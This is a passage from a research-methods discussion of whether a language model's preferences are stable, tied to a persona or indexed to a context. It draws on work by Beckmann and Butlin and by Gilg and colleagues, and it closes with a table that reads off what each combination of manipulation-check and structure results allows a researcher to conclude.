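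Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for sharply separate personas is limited. If personas blend gradually into one another, there may be no fact about when one ends and the next begins, and the third candidate becomes much less appealing.

Another response treats preferences as relative to a context. "The model prefers A to B" is then incomplete without a context, just as "it is raining" is incomplete without a place. On this view, the stable property is the rule that connects each context to a ranking. This is how Beckmann and Butlin interpret the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found, since it tracks what the current persona likes.

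Repeating the measurement within each context helps distinguish preferences indexed to a context from unstable ones. Suppose rankings from differently worded prompts correlate at 0.95 within each of two contexts and at 0.70 between them. The model then has two repeatable rankings, one for each context. If the correlation is 0.70 both within and between contexts, the context explains none of the disagreement, and the model is answering inconsistently.

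A researcher who indexes preferences to contexts can accommodate any result by adding another context. A preference that holds only for vlogs, and only when option A is on the left, is hardly a preference. The indexing rule is useful only if it predicts rankings in contexts the researcher hasn't yet tried. Preferences that vary by context could still belong to a unified agent, since people want different things at work and at home. But one would expect a unified agent's rankings to fit together, for example by serving the same aims in different circumstances.

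### What each result allows

The table below combines the manipulation check with the test of structure. "Held" means the result passed an equivalence test with a margin set in advance, and "changed" means the difference was larger than that produced by harmless rewordings. If a result meets neither condition, more data are needed.

| Did the manipulation change behavior? | The structure held | The structure changed |
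|---|---|---|
| Yes | The structure recurs across this change of task or persona. Call it more than a product of wording, familiarity or broad categories only if it also passes those checks. Claim that the model uses it only after an intervention on the activations. | The structure depends on the task or persona. If it repeats within each condition, treat it as indexed to context. If it doesn't, the model may have no stable structure here, or the read-out may be poor. |
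| No | The experiment did not test stability, because the model may have ignored the prompt. Repeat it with a stronger cue. | Suspect noise, an effect of extra text or a check that looked at the wrong behavior. If the change repeats and appears only in activations, the prompt altered the internal structure without a detected effect on answers. |
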